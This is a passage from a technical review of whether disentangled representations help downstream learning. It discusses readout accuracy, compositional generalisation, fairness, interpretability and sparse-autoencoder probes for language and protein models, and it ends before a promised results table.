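This accuracy correlated with puzzle accuracy more strongly than any disentanglement score did, at every stage of training examined and for both the VAEs and the BYOL encoders. Some disentanglement scores, such as FactorVAE and DCI, still correlated fairly strongly with puzzle accuracy among the VAEs, while the correlations among the BYOL encoders were mild or negative.

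The comparison among the VAEs is the most useful because their representations all have ten dimensions. BYOL representations vary in their number of dimensions, and having more could raise both readout and puzzle accuracy.

Van Steenkiste and colleagues had also computed a logistic regression accuracy, but Nai and colleagues argue that this earlier version, which trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each value of a factor, underestimated the accuracy. For example, if one dimension stores a horizontal position from 1 to 4, a linear yes-or-no classifier can't separate position 2 from positions 1, 3 and 4, because it has a single threshold. Multinomial logistic regression fits all the values together and can assign each one its own interval. Nai and colleagues used this version, which gave higher accuracies and a stronger correlation with puzzle performance.

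### Comparing encoders with similar readout

Disentanglement and readout accuracy rise together among the VAEs, so either could account for the other's correlation with puzzle accuracy. To separate them, Nai and colleagues compared each encoder with the five whose logistic regression accuracy was closest to its own:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{score}-\frac15\sum_{i\in N}\text{score}_i ,$$

where $N$ is the set of five neighbours. If an encoder has a FactorVAE score of 0.90 and its neighbours average 0.80, its adjusted score is 0.10. It is more disentangled than other encoders from which the factors are about equally easy to read.

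On Shapes3D, the adjusted scores correlated only mildly with the relation network's accuracy. Nai and colleagues conclude that disentanglement adds a small benefit during about the first 2,000 training steps, and that informativeness explains the rest of its apparent usefulness. Those steps use up to 64,000 labeled puzzles.

The adjustment probably makes the remaining benefit look smaller than it is. It removes the influence of readout from the disentanglement score but not from puzzle accuracy. If readout and puzzle accuracy have a correlation of 0.9, for example, a score unrelated to readout can have a correlation of at most

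$$\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx 0.44$$

with puzzle accuracy, even if it explains everything that readout doesn't. A mild correlation could therefore be a substantial part of what was left to explain. Noise in the five neighbours' scores would weaken the correlation further.

A deeper problem is that disentangling a code may be one way to make it easier to read. If a VAE separates size from position, and logistic regression can then predict size more accurately, the adjustment attributes the whole improvement to easier readout. It can detect only the benefits of disentanglement that don't come from easier readout.

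### What linear readout measures

A linear model's accuracy depends on both what information a code contains and how the code arranges it. An image's pixels, for example, contain all the information about the factors, yet a linear model does poorly on them. Nai and colleagues describe informativeness as what information the code has learned, but they acknowledge that their use of the term also includes how easy that information is to use.

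Their own comparison suggests that the arrangement of the information mattered more than the amount. When they replaced logistic regression with a small neural network, which can extract information stored in more complicated forms, the accuracies on Shapes3D barely differed between VAEs and predicted puzzle performance less well. They treat this as a flaw in the measurement, because the network is too capable. But the network is the better measure of how much information a code contains. If most VAEs contained nearly all of it, the differences in puzzle accuracy must have come mainly from how accessible it was.

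The study is evidence for linear accessibility, the ease with which a linear model can predict the factors, rather than for information content. Linear accessibility doesn't require one factor per dimension. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood and colleagues tested this with linearly mixed factor labels. On MPI3D, the mixed code had an explicitness of 1.0 when measured with models that start from a linear one, but only 0.72 with random forests. Noisy but separated factors scored 0.98 with random forests. Linear accessibility is therefore a sensible goal for someone who will train a linear model or a neural network, but less so for someone who will train trees.

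Eastwood and colleagues also compared 30 encoders on 14 simple tasks. Explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy of linear models and 0.88 with that of shallow random forests, while disentanglement and completeness were much weaker predictors for the linear models. Each task was to predict either a weighted sum of the factors or whether a factor was above its median, so explicitness, which measures how easily simple models predict the factors, was almost bound to correlate with accuracy. Labels also weren't scarce in these tasks. The puzzles are better evidence because solving them takes more than reading off a factor.

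### Not necessary and not helpful

Nai and colleagues conclude that abstract visual reasoning doesn't require disentanglement, in the sense of one factor per dimension. One good counterexample is enough to establish this, and their BYOL codes provide several. The difference in length doesn't affect this conclusion, since a long code that solves the puzzles can still be mixed.

Disentanglement could help with these puzzles even if a model can solve them without it. The comparison with BYOL can't settle whether it does, because BYOL's codes differ from the VAE codes in length and in how much information they contain, as well as in how well they separate the underlying factors.

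The evidence within the VAEs is more relevant, and it suggests a small benefit early in training beyond what readout explains. It provides little information about benefits that work through readout. For someone who can only train a ten-dimensional VAE, a more disentangled one may still be the better choice for the puzzles, because disentanglement and easy readout tend to occur together among those models. Someone who can use BYOL has less reason to prefer a disentangled model. Nai and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed a fairness task, but they acknowledge that limited computing resources led them to study only the reasoning task in detail.

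### Molecules and fifty labels

A 2026 comparison links linear accessibility to a large difference in the number of labels needed. It covers ten neural networks trained to predict properties of small organic molecules. These properties depend on a molecule's composition (how many atoms of each element it contains) and its geometry (how the atoms are arranged). The researchers removed from each network's representation everything that a linear model could predict from the composition. They then used ridge regression on what remained to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap, the difference in energy between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals.

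With 50 labelled molecules, the representation from a network called PaiNN explained 29.6% of the variance in the gap. The representation from another network, SchNet, explained 26.2% with 2,000 labelled molecules. Both representations have 128 dimensions, so their size can't explain the fortyfold difference in the number of labels.

The networks' earlier training can probably explain the difference between them. PaiNN had trained on the HOMO-LUMO gaps of 134,000 molecules, while SchNet had trained on the molecules' total energy. Most of the labels that PaiNN seemed to save had already been used to train its representation. When the researchers retrained PaiNN on energy, the variance it explained with 2,000 molecules fell from 53.3% to 31.0%, not far above SchNet's 26.2%. With only 50 molecules, all the networks trained on energy did worse than always predicting the average gap. The two networks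 also have different architectures, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

The result doesn't show whether each factor has its own dimension, because rotating a representation doesn't affect ridge regression. It also doesn't show that the other networks lacked the information. For a third network, MACE, trained on energies and forces from a much larger collection of materials, ridge regression explained 36% of the variance, while a small neural network explained 75% from the same representation.

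## Combinations and conditions not seen in training

The label-saving tests so far have used training and test images from the same distribution. But Bengio and colleagues' 2012 argument was largely about images unlike the labelled ones, such as hearts at new positions and sizes.

Researchers test unseen combinations and conditions by leaving some images out of training. The result depends heavily on whether they hide the images from the encoder or only from the predictor, the model that learns the downstream task from the code.

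| What is new | Encoder's training images | Predictor's labelled images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| a condition, for the predictor only | red and blue cubes | red cubes | blue cubes |
| a condition, for both | red and blue cubes | red and blue cubes | green cubes |
| a combination of familiar values | hearts everywhere, squares on the left | the same | squares on the right |

If the encoder was trained on images of blue cubes, it should give sensible codes for them, and only the predictor has to handle inputs it wasn't trained on. If the encoder has never processed such an image, the code itself may be wrong.

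### Robot images under new conditions

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested new conditions of both kinds. Their images show a three-jointed robot finger next to a cube. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's colour, rotation and two position coordinates. Because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, only about half of the 2.9 billion combinations are possible, and the factors are partly correlated. The data set has a million simulated images and 1,809 photographs of the real robot with known factor values.

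The study used 1,080 β-VAEs, half trained without supervision and half trained on pairs of images that differ in one factor. The unsupervised models mixed the factors, but 29% of the models trained on pairs had a DCI disentanglement score above 99%. The study therefore includes fully separated codes, which were rare in the 2019 experiment.

The encoders trained on images with eight of the twelve cube colours. The predictors, either boosted trees or small neural networks, then learned to predict the other six factors from up to 10,000 labelled images. In some tests, the predictors trained on one or four of the eight colours and were tested on the rest. In others, they trained on all eight and were tested on photographs or on images with the four colours left out of the encoders' training. The table summarises how well disentanglement predicted a low error.

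| Test images | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| colours new to the predictor only | strongly | mildly, with a gain mainly at very high disentanglement |
| colours new to the encoder too | weakly, but noticeably | hardly |
| photographs | hardly, if at all | hardly, if at all |

Disentanglement predicts performance on unfamiliar data for tree-based predictors when the encoder has already trained on the new conditions. The paper's abstract calls it "a good predictor" without these limits, which is too broad. When the encoder had not trained on the new conditions, adding noise to its training images improved performance significantly. With that noise, the average error in predicting the cube's position from photographs was below 5% of the position's range on each axis. The noise made no difference when the colours were new only to the predictor.

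A small example shows why the predictor matters. Suppose the task is to predict position $p$, and the colour $h$ is 0 in every labelled image but 1 at test time. The table gives the size of the error for three codes. "Least squares" means, of the solutions that fit the labels, the one with the smallest weights.

| Code | Least squares | Predictor that reads one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| separated: $(p,\;h)$ | 0 | 0 |
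| rotated: $(p+h,\;p-h)$ | 0 | 1 |
| skewed: $(p+h,\;p)$ | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |

During training, both numbers of the rotated code equal $p$, so a tree can use either one. Its prediction is then off by 1 when the colour changes. Least squares averages the two numbers, and the colour cancels out. In the skewed code, the colour affects only the first number, so averaging removes half of its effect.

Dittadi and colleagues' explanation is that neural networks can undo the mixing, given enough data and capacity. That explanation can't be complete for predictors trained only on red cubes, because data without variation in colour can't show how colour affects the code, however much of it there is. Whether such a predictor works on other colours must then depend on which solution training happens to find among the many that fit the red cubes equally well.

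More disentangled models already gave the trees better accuracy under familiar conditions, and among the models trained on pairs, they also reconstructed images better. These advantages may explain some of their lower error on new colours. The increase in error from familiar to new colours would be a better measure of robustness.

### Graded tests of new combinations

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) tested new combinations at several levels of difficulty. The dSprites tests left out some of the images.

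| Test | Images left out |
|---|---|
| one combination missing ("recombination-to-element") | ovals in one corner, within one range of sizes and rotations |
| a range of combinations missing ("recombination-to-range") | all squares in the right half |
| extrapolation | all shapes in the right half |

For their easiest test, Montero and colleagues divided each of the five factors into three ranges, giving 243 combinations, and removed one. A harder test removes every image with a square in the right half, about a sixth of the total. The training data still include squares on the left and hearts and ovals on the right, so they cover both parts of the missing combination. In extrapolation, the training data include no shapes in the tested positions, and Montero and colleagues acknowledge that a compositional code may not be enough for that.

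Ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs all reconstructed the missing images when one combination was left out of training. They all failed the other two tests on both dSprites and Shapes3D, and more disentangled models did no better.

None of these models separated the factors perfectly, so the study also included a decoder trained directly on the true factor values. It had a lower average error than the full models but still couldn't draw the missing combinations, even though its input separated the factors perfectly.

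The failures looked different, though. Models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place. Models with more disentangled codes drew a familiar shape there, such as an oval instead of a square, in effect replacing the unseen combination with one they had trained on.

A composition task tested whether plain reconstruction gives a model too little reason to combine factors. The model receives two images and an instruction, such as redrawing the first image with the shape from the second. Training on this task produced highly disentangled codes without any extra penalty. But when a range of combinations was missing from training, the average loss was 346 on the held-out images and 50 on the training images. When only one combination was missing, the held-out loss was lower than the training loss (14 versus 37).

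### Whether the encoder or the decoder fails

A bad reconstruction can come from the encoder or the decoder. The decoder trained on true factor values shows that a decoder can fail by itself. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) examined the codes and found that encoders fail too.

Models trained on the composition task separated the factors nearly perfectly on the training images. Each held-out image was then checked to see whether its code was where its factor values implied it should be. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes had shifted towards those of familiar combinations. On MPI3D, which contains images of a robotic arm, the shift was smaller but the codes were more scattered. The errors were mostly in shape, while position and colour were usually correct.

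Encoders trained with labels to output the factor values directly failed in the same way. These encoders have a separate output for every factor by construction, so a poor unsupervised objective can't have caused their failure.

The models did succeed at some tests with a range of combinations missing. On Shapes3D, they handled pairs of floor and wall colours that had never appeared together in training, and on MPI3D, familiar shapes against a background colour that had never appeared with them. Montero and colleagues explain these successes by which pixels each factor affects. The floor and the wall occupy different parts of the image, so an encoder can extract each colour from its own region, while shape and position affect the same pixels. To recognise a square on the right, the encoder has to treat it as a shifted version of the squares on the left, and nothing in its training data forces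 it to do this.

(On Shapes3D the successful test also left out only about half as many images as the failed one. The result on MPI3D makes it less likely that this explains the difference.)

### Predicting the factors of unfamiliar images

Downstream tasks usually require predicting something about an image rather than generating one. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared 17 approaches on prediction, training over 2,000 models. The approaches included unsupervised and weakly supervised disentanglement methods, networks trained directly on factor labels, and networks pre-trained on large collections of photographs. Each model was trained on about 30% of the images. The remaining images had either unseen combinations of factor values, values between those seen in training, or values outside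 that range.

Accuracy dropped for every kind of approach, most clearly on the real images of MPI3D. Shapes3D was a partial exception, where many models handled everything except extrapolation. When only one factor had unfamiliar values, the models predicted the other factors nearly as accurately as usual. For the unfamiliar factor, they tended to predict values within the range they had trained on. For example, a model trained on small and medium hearts would underestimate the size of a large one but still locate it.

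Among the disentanglement methods, DCI disentanglement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.63, though this varied by data set and type of test. These methods did worse overall than networks trained directly on the labels. Schott and colleagues computed DCI on codes for both the training and test images, so a high score partly means that the encoder had already placed the unfamiliar images correctly, which is most of the task. When they gave the predictor codes that separated the factors perfectly on the test images, it explained at least 99% of the variance, so the main difficulty was getting such codes for images unlike the training data.

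Mahon and colleagues, whose corrected disentanglement scores require a different dimension for each factor, ran a related test. They left out every image with a particular combination of shape and size, trained an encoder on the rest, and trained a small neural network to predict both factors from the encoder's codes. The table shows the β-VAE's accuracy on held-out combinations and on a random split, rescaled so that chance gives 0.

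| Data set | Shape, held-out pairs | Shape, random split | Size, held-out pairs | Size, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0% | 82% | 62% | 66% |
| Shapes3D | 33% | 96% | 68% | 97% |
| MPI3D | 89% | 91% | 4% | 77% |

On dSprites, the network predicted both factors correctly in 0% of held-out cases, which Mahon and colleagues compare with 89% on a random split. The 89% can't be the accuracy for both factors together, because accuracy for size alone was only 66%. It matches the average over all factors reported elsewhere in the paper. Comparing each factor separately is more informative. On dSprites, accuracy for size hardly fell while accuracy for shape collapsed, and on MPI3D the reverse happened. This looks like the substitution that Montero and colleagues saw, in which the model keeps one factor and changes the other, producing a combination seen in training.

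Even a method trained with labels for all the factors scored about 0% for both factors on held-out pairs, compared with at least 95% on random splits. The predictor could in principle cause this by learning that a certain size never occurs with a square. A linear classifier is less able to learn such an exception and did even worse overall, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because it also predicts factors from these codes less accurately in general.

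Mahon and colleagues dispute the finding that disentanglement and generalisation are unrelated. Across their models, accuracy on held-out pairs correlated at 0.85 with their single-neuron classification score and at 0.46 with DCI disentanglement. But accuracy on dSprites and MPI3D was close to zero for every model, so the evidence comes mainly from six models on Shapes3D. More disentanglement may well help a little, but even the best of the six, which was trained with some labels, got both factors right only about 30% of the time.

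Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they choose which images to leave out of training. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 supervised vision models and varied how many relevant factors a test image shares with its closest training image. Suppose shape, size and colour are relevant, and the test image shows a small blue cube. The test is fairly easy if the training set contains small blue balls, but much harder if no training image shares more than one of the three values. On dSprites and Shapes3D, with the same amount of training data, most models were almost perfect when the test images shared at least two factors with training images, and struggled when some shared only one.

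The best models used a separate network for each factor. On MPI3D they predicted all the factors correctly for 71% of the hard test images, compared with 42% for a single network of the same type. Camposampiero and colleagues got part of this gain by giving each factor its own first layer and final classifier and sharing all the layers between. This reached 54% and made the network at most 16% larger, while fully separate networks add 300% to 600%. Separate processing helps, but a network trained only to recognise shape can still depend on the object's position.

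### How later layers overwrite separated inputs

The decoder's failure on true factor values is puzzling, because its input separated the factors completely. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simpler task. A network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, in separate parts of its input and has to draw a blurry dot at that position. The training images include no dots in a square region, which is in the middle of the picture or in a corner. Every $x$ and every $y$ still occurs in training, but many combinations don't.

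For a position in the missing region, the network typically drew several dots, some with the right $x$ and others with the right $y$. Liang and colleagues found that the output was close to a sum of training images that matched the requested position in one coordinate. The network had used the separated inputs to retrieve memorised pictures. It had learned something closer to drawing the pixels that match in either $x$ or $y$, while drawing a single dot requires the pixels that match in both.

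They also followed the separation through the layers. If $J$ holds the derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to $x$ and $y$, and $g=J^{T}J$, their measure is

$$1-\frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}|+|g_{yy}|}.$$

The measure is 1 when changes in $x$ and $y$ move the activations in orthogonal directions, and 0.5 at worst. It would also be 1 in the final image if the network drew a round dot correctly, since moving the dot right and moving it up change the pixels in orthogonal directions. In the trained networks, it fell from layer to layer. Training only rewards correct pictures outside the missing region, so the later layers can mix the coordinates again without increasing the training loss.

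One of the two remedies that worked changes the network so that it first produces a separate image for each value of $x$ and each value of $y$, with penalties that keep these images simple. The images became vertical stripes for $x$ and horizontal stripes for $y$, and later layers only had to find where two stripes cross. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on positions seen in training and the highest on positions left out of it.

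The other remedy changes the training data. Liang and colleagues added images of single stripes, each showing only one coordinate. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at positions it had never seen, and a modest number of dot images taught it to keep only the crossing point. Adding stripes also reduced the amount of data needed. For pictures $N$ pixels wide, the number of training images required grew roughly as $N^3$ with dots alone, but only in proportion to $N$ with stripes and dots together.

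Separate factors do produce a saving here, but the stripes are extra supervision, and they suit this task unusually well. A stripe can show "$x=14$" without fixing a $y$, but it is much less clear how to draw "square" without choosing a position, and shape caused most of the trouble on dSprites. Liang and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the remedies work on realistic images.

### An argument that some structure is necessary

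The structure of a code can matter for new combinations, although these experiments might suggest otherwise. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove, under certain assumptions, that it matters for a fixed encoder with a linear classifier for each of $k$ concepts, such as whether the image contains a cat.

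1. Each concept has two values.
2. The classifiers train by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification.
3. They train on only some of the $2^k$ combinations but classify every combination correctly. This has to work for any training set of a permitted kind, such as one starting combination plus the $k$ combinations that differ from it in one concept.
4. The predicted probabilities are the same whichever permitted training set one uses.

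Under these assumptions, the code $z_c$ for a combination $c$ must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes for different concepts must be orthogonal:

$$z_c=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_{i,c_i},\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0})=0\ \text{ for } i\neq j.$$

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. The probabilities can stay constant only if every training example is the same distance from the boundary. Changing one concept must then move the code parallel to the boundaries of all the other concepts.

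With the skewed code from the robot example, a classifier can fail on a combination it didn't see in training. Let $p$ and $h$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose a classifier for $p$ trains on three of the four combinations, with codes (0, 0) for $p=0$ and (1, 1) and (2, 1) for $p=1$. The best boundary is the line where the two numbers add up to 1. The missing combination, $p=0$ and $h=1$, has the code (1, 0), which lies exactly on that line, so the classifier can't classify it. With the rotated code, the missing combination is at (1, −1), safely on the correct side.

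With a milder skew, the classifier would be right for any choice of three combinations, though its confidence would vary. The need for exact right angles therefore comes from the fourth assumption, the least realistic one. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

They also measured how closely existing encoders fit the linear pattern, using the CLIP and SigLIP families, which train on images with captions, and the DINO family, which trains on images alone. Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the codes, compared with 12% to 42% for an untrained network. The average similarity between directions for different concepts was about 0.1, where 0 is orthogonal, compared with 0.32 without training. Classifiers were also more accurate on combinations they had not trained on when the encoder fit the linear pattern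 more closely. This is a correlation between models that differ in many other ways, and the encoders may have seen those combinations in their own training.

### Why separated factors can still be insufficient

The theorem and the failed experiments are compatible, partly because they concern different sets of images. The theorem requires the structure to hold for the codes of all combinations, including those missing from training. A code meets this requirement if each binary factor has its own dimension for every possible image. Montero and colleagues' encoders separated the factors on the training images but misplaced the codes of new combinations. A disentanglement score computed only on familiar combinations can't detect this failure.

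Generalization also depends on the task after the encoder. A linear classifier only has to use one factor and ignore the rest, which is easy when the code separates them. Schott and colleagues got near-perfect predictions this way from ideal codes. A decoder, however, has to combine the factors. Whether a given pixel is white depends on shape and position together, so it can't be computed by adding a contribution from "square" to one from "on the right". Separating the factors doesn't determine how to combine them, and a network can fit all its training images without learning a rule that works on new ones.

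The structure the theorem requires is also weaker than disentanglement in one respect. It allows any rotation of a separated code, so no dimension has to correspond to a single factor. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that this structure is enough for generalisation in the same setting. With ten binary concepts, a linear classifier could then learn from 11 well-chosen, fully labelled combinations out of 1,024, which is close to the saving Bengio and colleagues hoped for.

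When labels are scarce, it therefore seems best to train the encoder on unlabelled images that include the unusual combinations and conditions, if such images exist. Those combinations and conditions are then missing only from the predictor's training data, the situation in which disentanglement helped most in the robot study.

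## Fairness and interpretability as reasons to disentangle

A disentangled representation might be worth having even if it never reduces the number of labels a downstream task needs. In the paper reporting the null result, Locatello and colleagues called for research on concrete benefits of disentanglement and named fairness and interpretability as two uses they had not tested. Fairness here means a prediction doesn't vary with a property that shouldn't affect it. Interpretability means a person can understand and use the individual dimensions.

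### How independent factors lead to unfair predictions

*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) considers images that depend on several independent factors. A classifier has to predict one factor, the target, without being influenced by another, the sensitive factor. The sensitive factor is unrecorded, perhaps for privacy reasons, so neither the encoder nor the classifier can correct for it. The fairness criterion is demographic parity, which requires the classifier to give each answer at the same rate for every value of the sensitive factor.

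Because the target and the sensitive factor are independent, a classifier that is always right satisfies demographic parity, but one that makes mistakes may not. The four images from the start of the report, all equally common, can serve as an example, with size as the target and horizontal position as the sensitive factor. A decision tree limited to one split can use either the size dimension of the separated code or the first number of the mixed code, which is size plus position.

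| Image | Size dimension | Tree's answer | Size plus position | Tree's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small, on the left | −1 | small | −2 | small |
| large, on the left | 1 | large | 0 | small |
| small, on the right | −1 | small | 0 | small |
| large, on the right | 1 | large | 2 | large |

With the mixed code, the tree classifies 75% of shapes correctly, the best a single split can do. It classifies every shape on the right correctly but never classifies one on the left as large, although half of them are. A second split would remove both the error and the unfairness.

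Locatello and colleagues also prove that even an ideal classifier can be unfair. In their example, the image is $x=\min(y,s)$, where the target $y$ and the sensitive factor $s$ are each 0 or 1. This is like a photograph that shows an object only if the object is there ($y=1$) and the light is on ($s=1$). If $y$ and $s$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, there is a one-in-three chance that an object is there when the photograph shows none. A classifier that reports the correct probabilities then predicts an object with an average probability of 1/3 when the light is off and 2/3 when it is on, although the true rate is 1/2 in both cases. Photographs taken with the light off contain no information about whether the object is there, so, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge, no representation could make the predictions both accurate and fair. The theorem shows that training for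 accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness, but experiments are needed to find out whether disentanglement helps.

### Unfairness across 12,600 encoders

Their measure compares the classifier's answers overall with its answers for each value of the sensitive factor:

$$\text{unfairness}(\hat y)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} TV\big(p(\hat y),\,p(\hat y\mid s)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of values of the sensitive factor, and $TV$, the total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The tree on the mixed code predicts "large" for 25% of all images, 0% of those on the left and 50% of those on the right. Both sides differ from the overall rate by 0.25, so the tree's unfairness is 0.25, compared with 0 for the tree on the separated code.

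The researchers trained boosted trees on the codes from each of the 12,600 models in the null-result study, using 10,000 labelled images. For each model, they used every pair of factors in turn as target and sensitive factor, and averaged the unfairness across pairs. They evaluated more than 90,000 classifiers. On five of the seven data sets, unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 for some models, even though every pair of factors was independent.

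Models with higher disentanglement scores were fairer on all seven data sets, for every score except Modularity. DCI disentanglement correlated most strongly with fairness, followed by MIG, BetaVAE, FactorVAE and SAP.

Accuracy could explain this, since the more disentangled models also tended to be more accurate, and accuracy limits unfairness. Within any group, the proportions a classifier predicts can differ from the true proportions by at most its error rate for that group. If the sensitive values are equally common, unfairness is therefore at most twice the overall error rate, or 0.10 for a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

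Locatello and colleagues adjusted for accuracy using the five-neighbour comparison that Nai and colleagues later used for the puzzles, here matching models by average accuracy. They adjusted both the unfairness and disentanglement scores. The correlations weakened but mostly remained. The exceptions were Modularity, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, and MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP on SmallNORB.

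This is decent evidence that separation itself benefits trees. Among equally accurate models, the more disentangled ones seem to make mistakes that depend less on the other factors, as in the small example. The adjustment for accuracy isn't perfect, because two models with the same average accuracy can be wrong about different factors.

The researchers also found a way to choose a fairer model without knowing the sensitive factor. The classifier with the highest accuracy on the target was fairer than a randomly chosen one in 84.2% of trials. They suggest that disentanglement improves both accuracy and fairness, though it is probably not the only cause. Accuracy also limits how unfair a classifier can be, which may explain much of the result without disentanglement.

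### The reanalysis with logistic regression

Nai and colleagues had found that easily readable information was more useful than disentanglement for reasoning puzzles. They repeated the fairness test on Shapes3D, using their own VAE and BYOL encoders and logistic regression instead of trees. The table shows correlations with unfairness, so a negative number means encoders with higher scores gave fairer predictions.

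| Score | VAEs | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression accuracy | −0.96 | −0.97 |
| BetaVAE | −0.64 | −0.12 |
| FactorVAE | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| SAP | −0.32 | 0.52 |
| DCI disentanglement | −0.26 | not computed |
| MED | −0.26 | 0.49 |
| MIG | −0.03 | 0.40 |

Nai and colleagues conclude that informativeness matters most here too. But the result in the first row is close to true by construction, because they used logistic regression with 10,000 labels both to measure informativeness and as the classifier whose fairness they measured. It mostly confirms that accurate classifiers are fair when the factors are independent.

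DCI disentanglement and MIG were the best predictors of fairness with trees, but they predict it only weakly with logistic regression, and for BYOL a higher MIG goes with less fairness. This is roughly what one would expect if a linear classifier can undo much of the mixing of factors and a tree can't. (The BYOL codes also differ in length, which may distort the BYOL column.) So someone who uses a linear classifier should probably just look for an encoder that makes it accurate, while someone who uses trees has some additional reason to want separated factors.

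Neither study is much like a real fairness problem, because the sensitive factors are attributes like wall colour and are independent of the target. In real data, sensitive factors and targets are often correlated, and then a perfectly accurate classifier violates demographic parity. Locatello and colleagues left dependent factors to later work.

### Inspecting, editing and removing a factor

Researchers inspect a model by changing one dimension of its code and decoding the result, and the same operation edits an image. In the separated code from the small example, changing the first number from −1 to 1 makes a small shape large without moving it. Changing the first number of the mixed code from −2 to 2 also makes the shape large, but moves it from left to right as well.

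In a disentangled code, deleting a dimension can remove a factor, such as one that a classifier shouldn't use. Without its second number, the separated code has no information about position. Without its second number, the mixed code still determines the position for half the images, and it loses some information about size. Deletion removes a factor completely only if no other dimension carries information about it, and someone has to know which dimension to delete.

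Most of the evidence for these uses is demonstrations, typically rows of decoded images in which one dimension varies. They show how a model behaves on the chosen examples, but they don't measure whether people understand that model better than they understand another.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, did measure this. Participants see two pictures that a decoder generated from random codes, with a control such as a slider for each dimension of the first picture's code. They adjust the controls to try to match the second picture closely enough, and may move on if they haven't succeeded after a set time. The researchers ran large experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and smaller sessions in which people thought aloud.

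They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a generator controlled by the true factors, each with five dimensions, on dSprites and on a data set of curves that combine a straight line with a sine wave. Performance on the task distinguished the true factors from the autoencoder's mixed code much more reliably than a simpler test in which people guessed the value of one hidden dimension did. The results on MNIST's handwritten digits suggested that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models easier for people to understand.

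This is better evidence than a row of pictures, and it doesn't depend on labels. But the task is to edit a picture one dimension at a time, which is what a separated code makes easy. We don't yet know whether a scientist or a doctor would learn more about their own data this way. Ross and colleagues deliberately measured understanding rather than performance on such later tasks.

### Probing language models with few labels

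The question about labels has come up again with large language models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. It rebuilds them from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero at a time. Researchers hope that each number in that list, called a feature, represents one understandable concept. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes the method as "an effective disentangler".

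If that is right, a classifier that uses a few features should need few labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The classifiers, called probes, took as input the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, at the last token of each text.

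Five baseline methods used the original activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. For the sparse-autoencoder probes, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty on them.

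The researchers' main comparison, the "quiver of arrows", tests whether sparse-autoencoder probes help someone who already has the five baselines. For each task, they select the method with the best validation score and record its test score, once with the probes among the options and once without. Selecting by validation score prevents them from using the test data to pick a method that scored well by chance.

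They varied the number of training examples in 20 steps from 2 to 1,024, and adding the sparse-autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average gain at any size. Unbalanced classes didn't change that. These probes also did worse on average across the tasks than plain logistic regression on the original activations, including when some labels were wrong. The core results were similar for a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B.

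Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that sparse-autoencoder probes using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text had a slight advantage on one data set. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 tasks, the sparse-autoencoder probes won 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. Their share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use information from the whole text.

The negative result is surprising because sparse predictors should benefit most from separated codes when labels are scarce and features are numerous, as they were in this test. One possible reason is that searching through so many features requires labels. Suppose 131,000 irrelevant features are each active on a random 10% of texts. With two examples per class, about 2,100 of them would be active on all of one class and none of the other by chance. With five per class, the expected number is 1.5, and with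 ten it is practically zero. Such chance matches can't explain why there was no gain with hundreds of examples.

More likely, either the features don't separate the relevant concepts well enough, or a linear classifier can already find those concepts easily in the original activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that even a language model's true features might offer only a mild advantage.

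*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a design that would also suit the original question about disentanglement. It trains the same simple probe for every method on the same 1 to 256 labelled documents per class, and repeats this with five random draws. It summarises each learning curve by the area under it, with each doubling of the labels counting equally. The paper plots differences from BatchTopK, an existing type of sparse autoencoder.

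### A small advantage with proteins

*Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh, 2025) reports a more positive result. The study used ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, to predict measured properties such as fluorescence using 8 to 384 labelled variants of a protein. The sparse autoencoder's features did better than ESM2's own outputs in 58% of all tests. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured values when the test variants were a random sample, averaged over six data sets.

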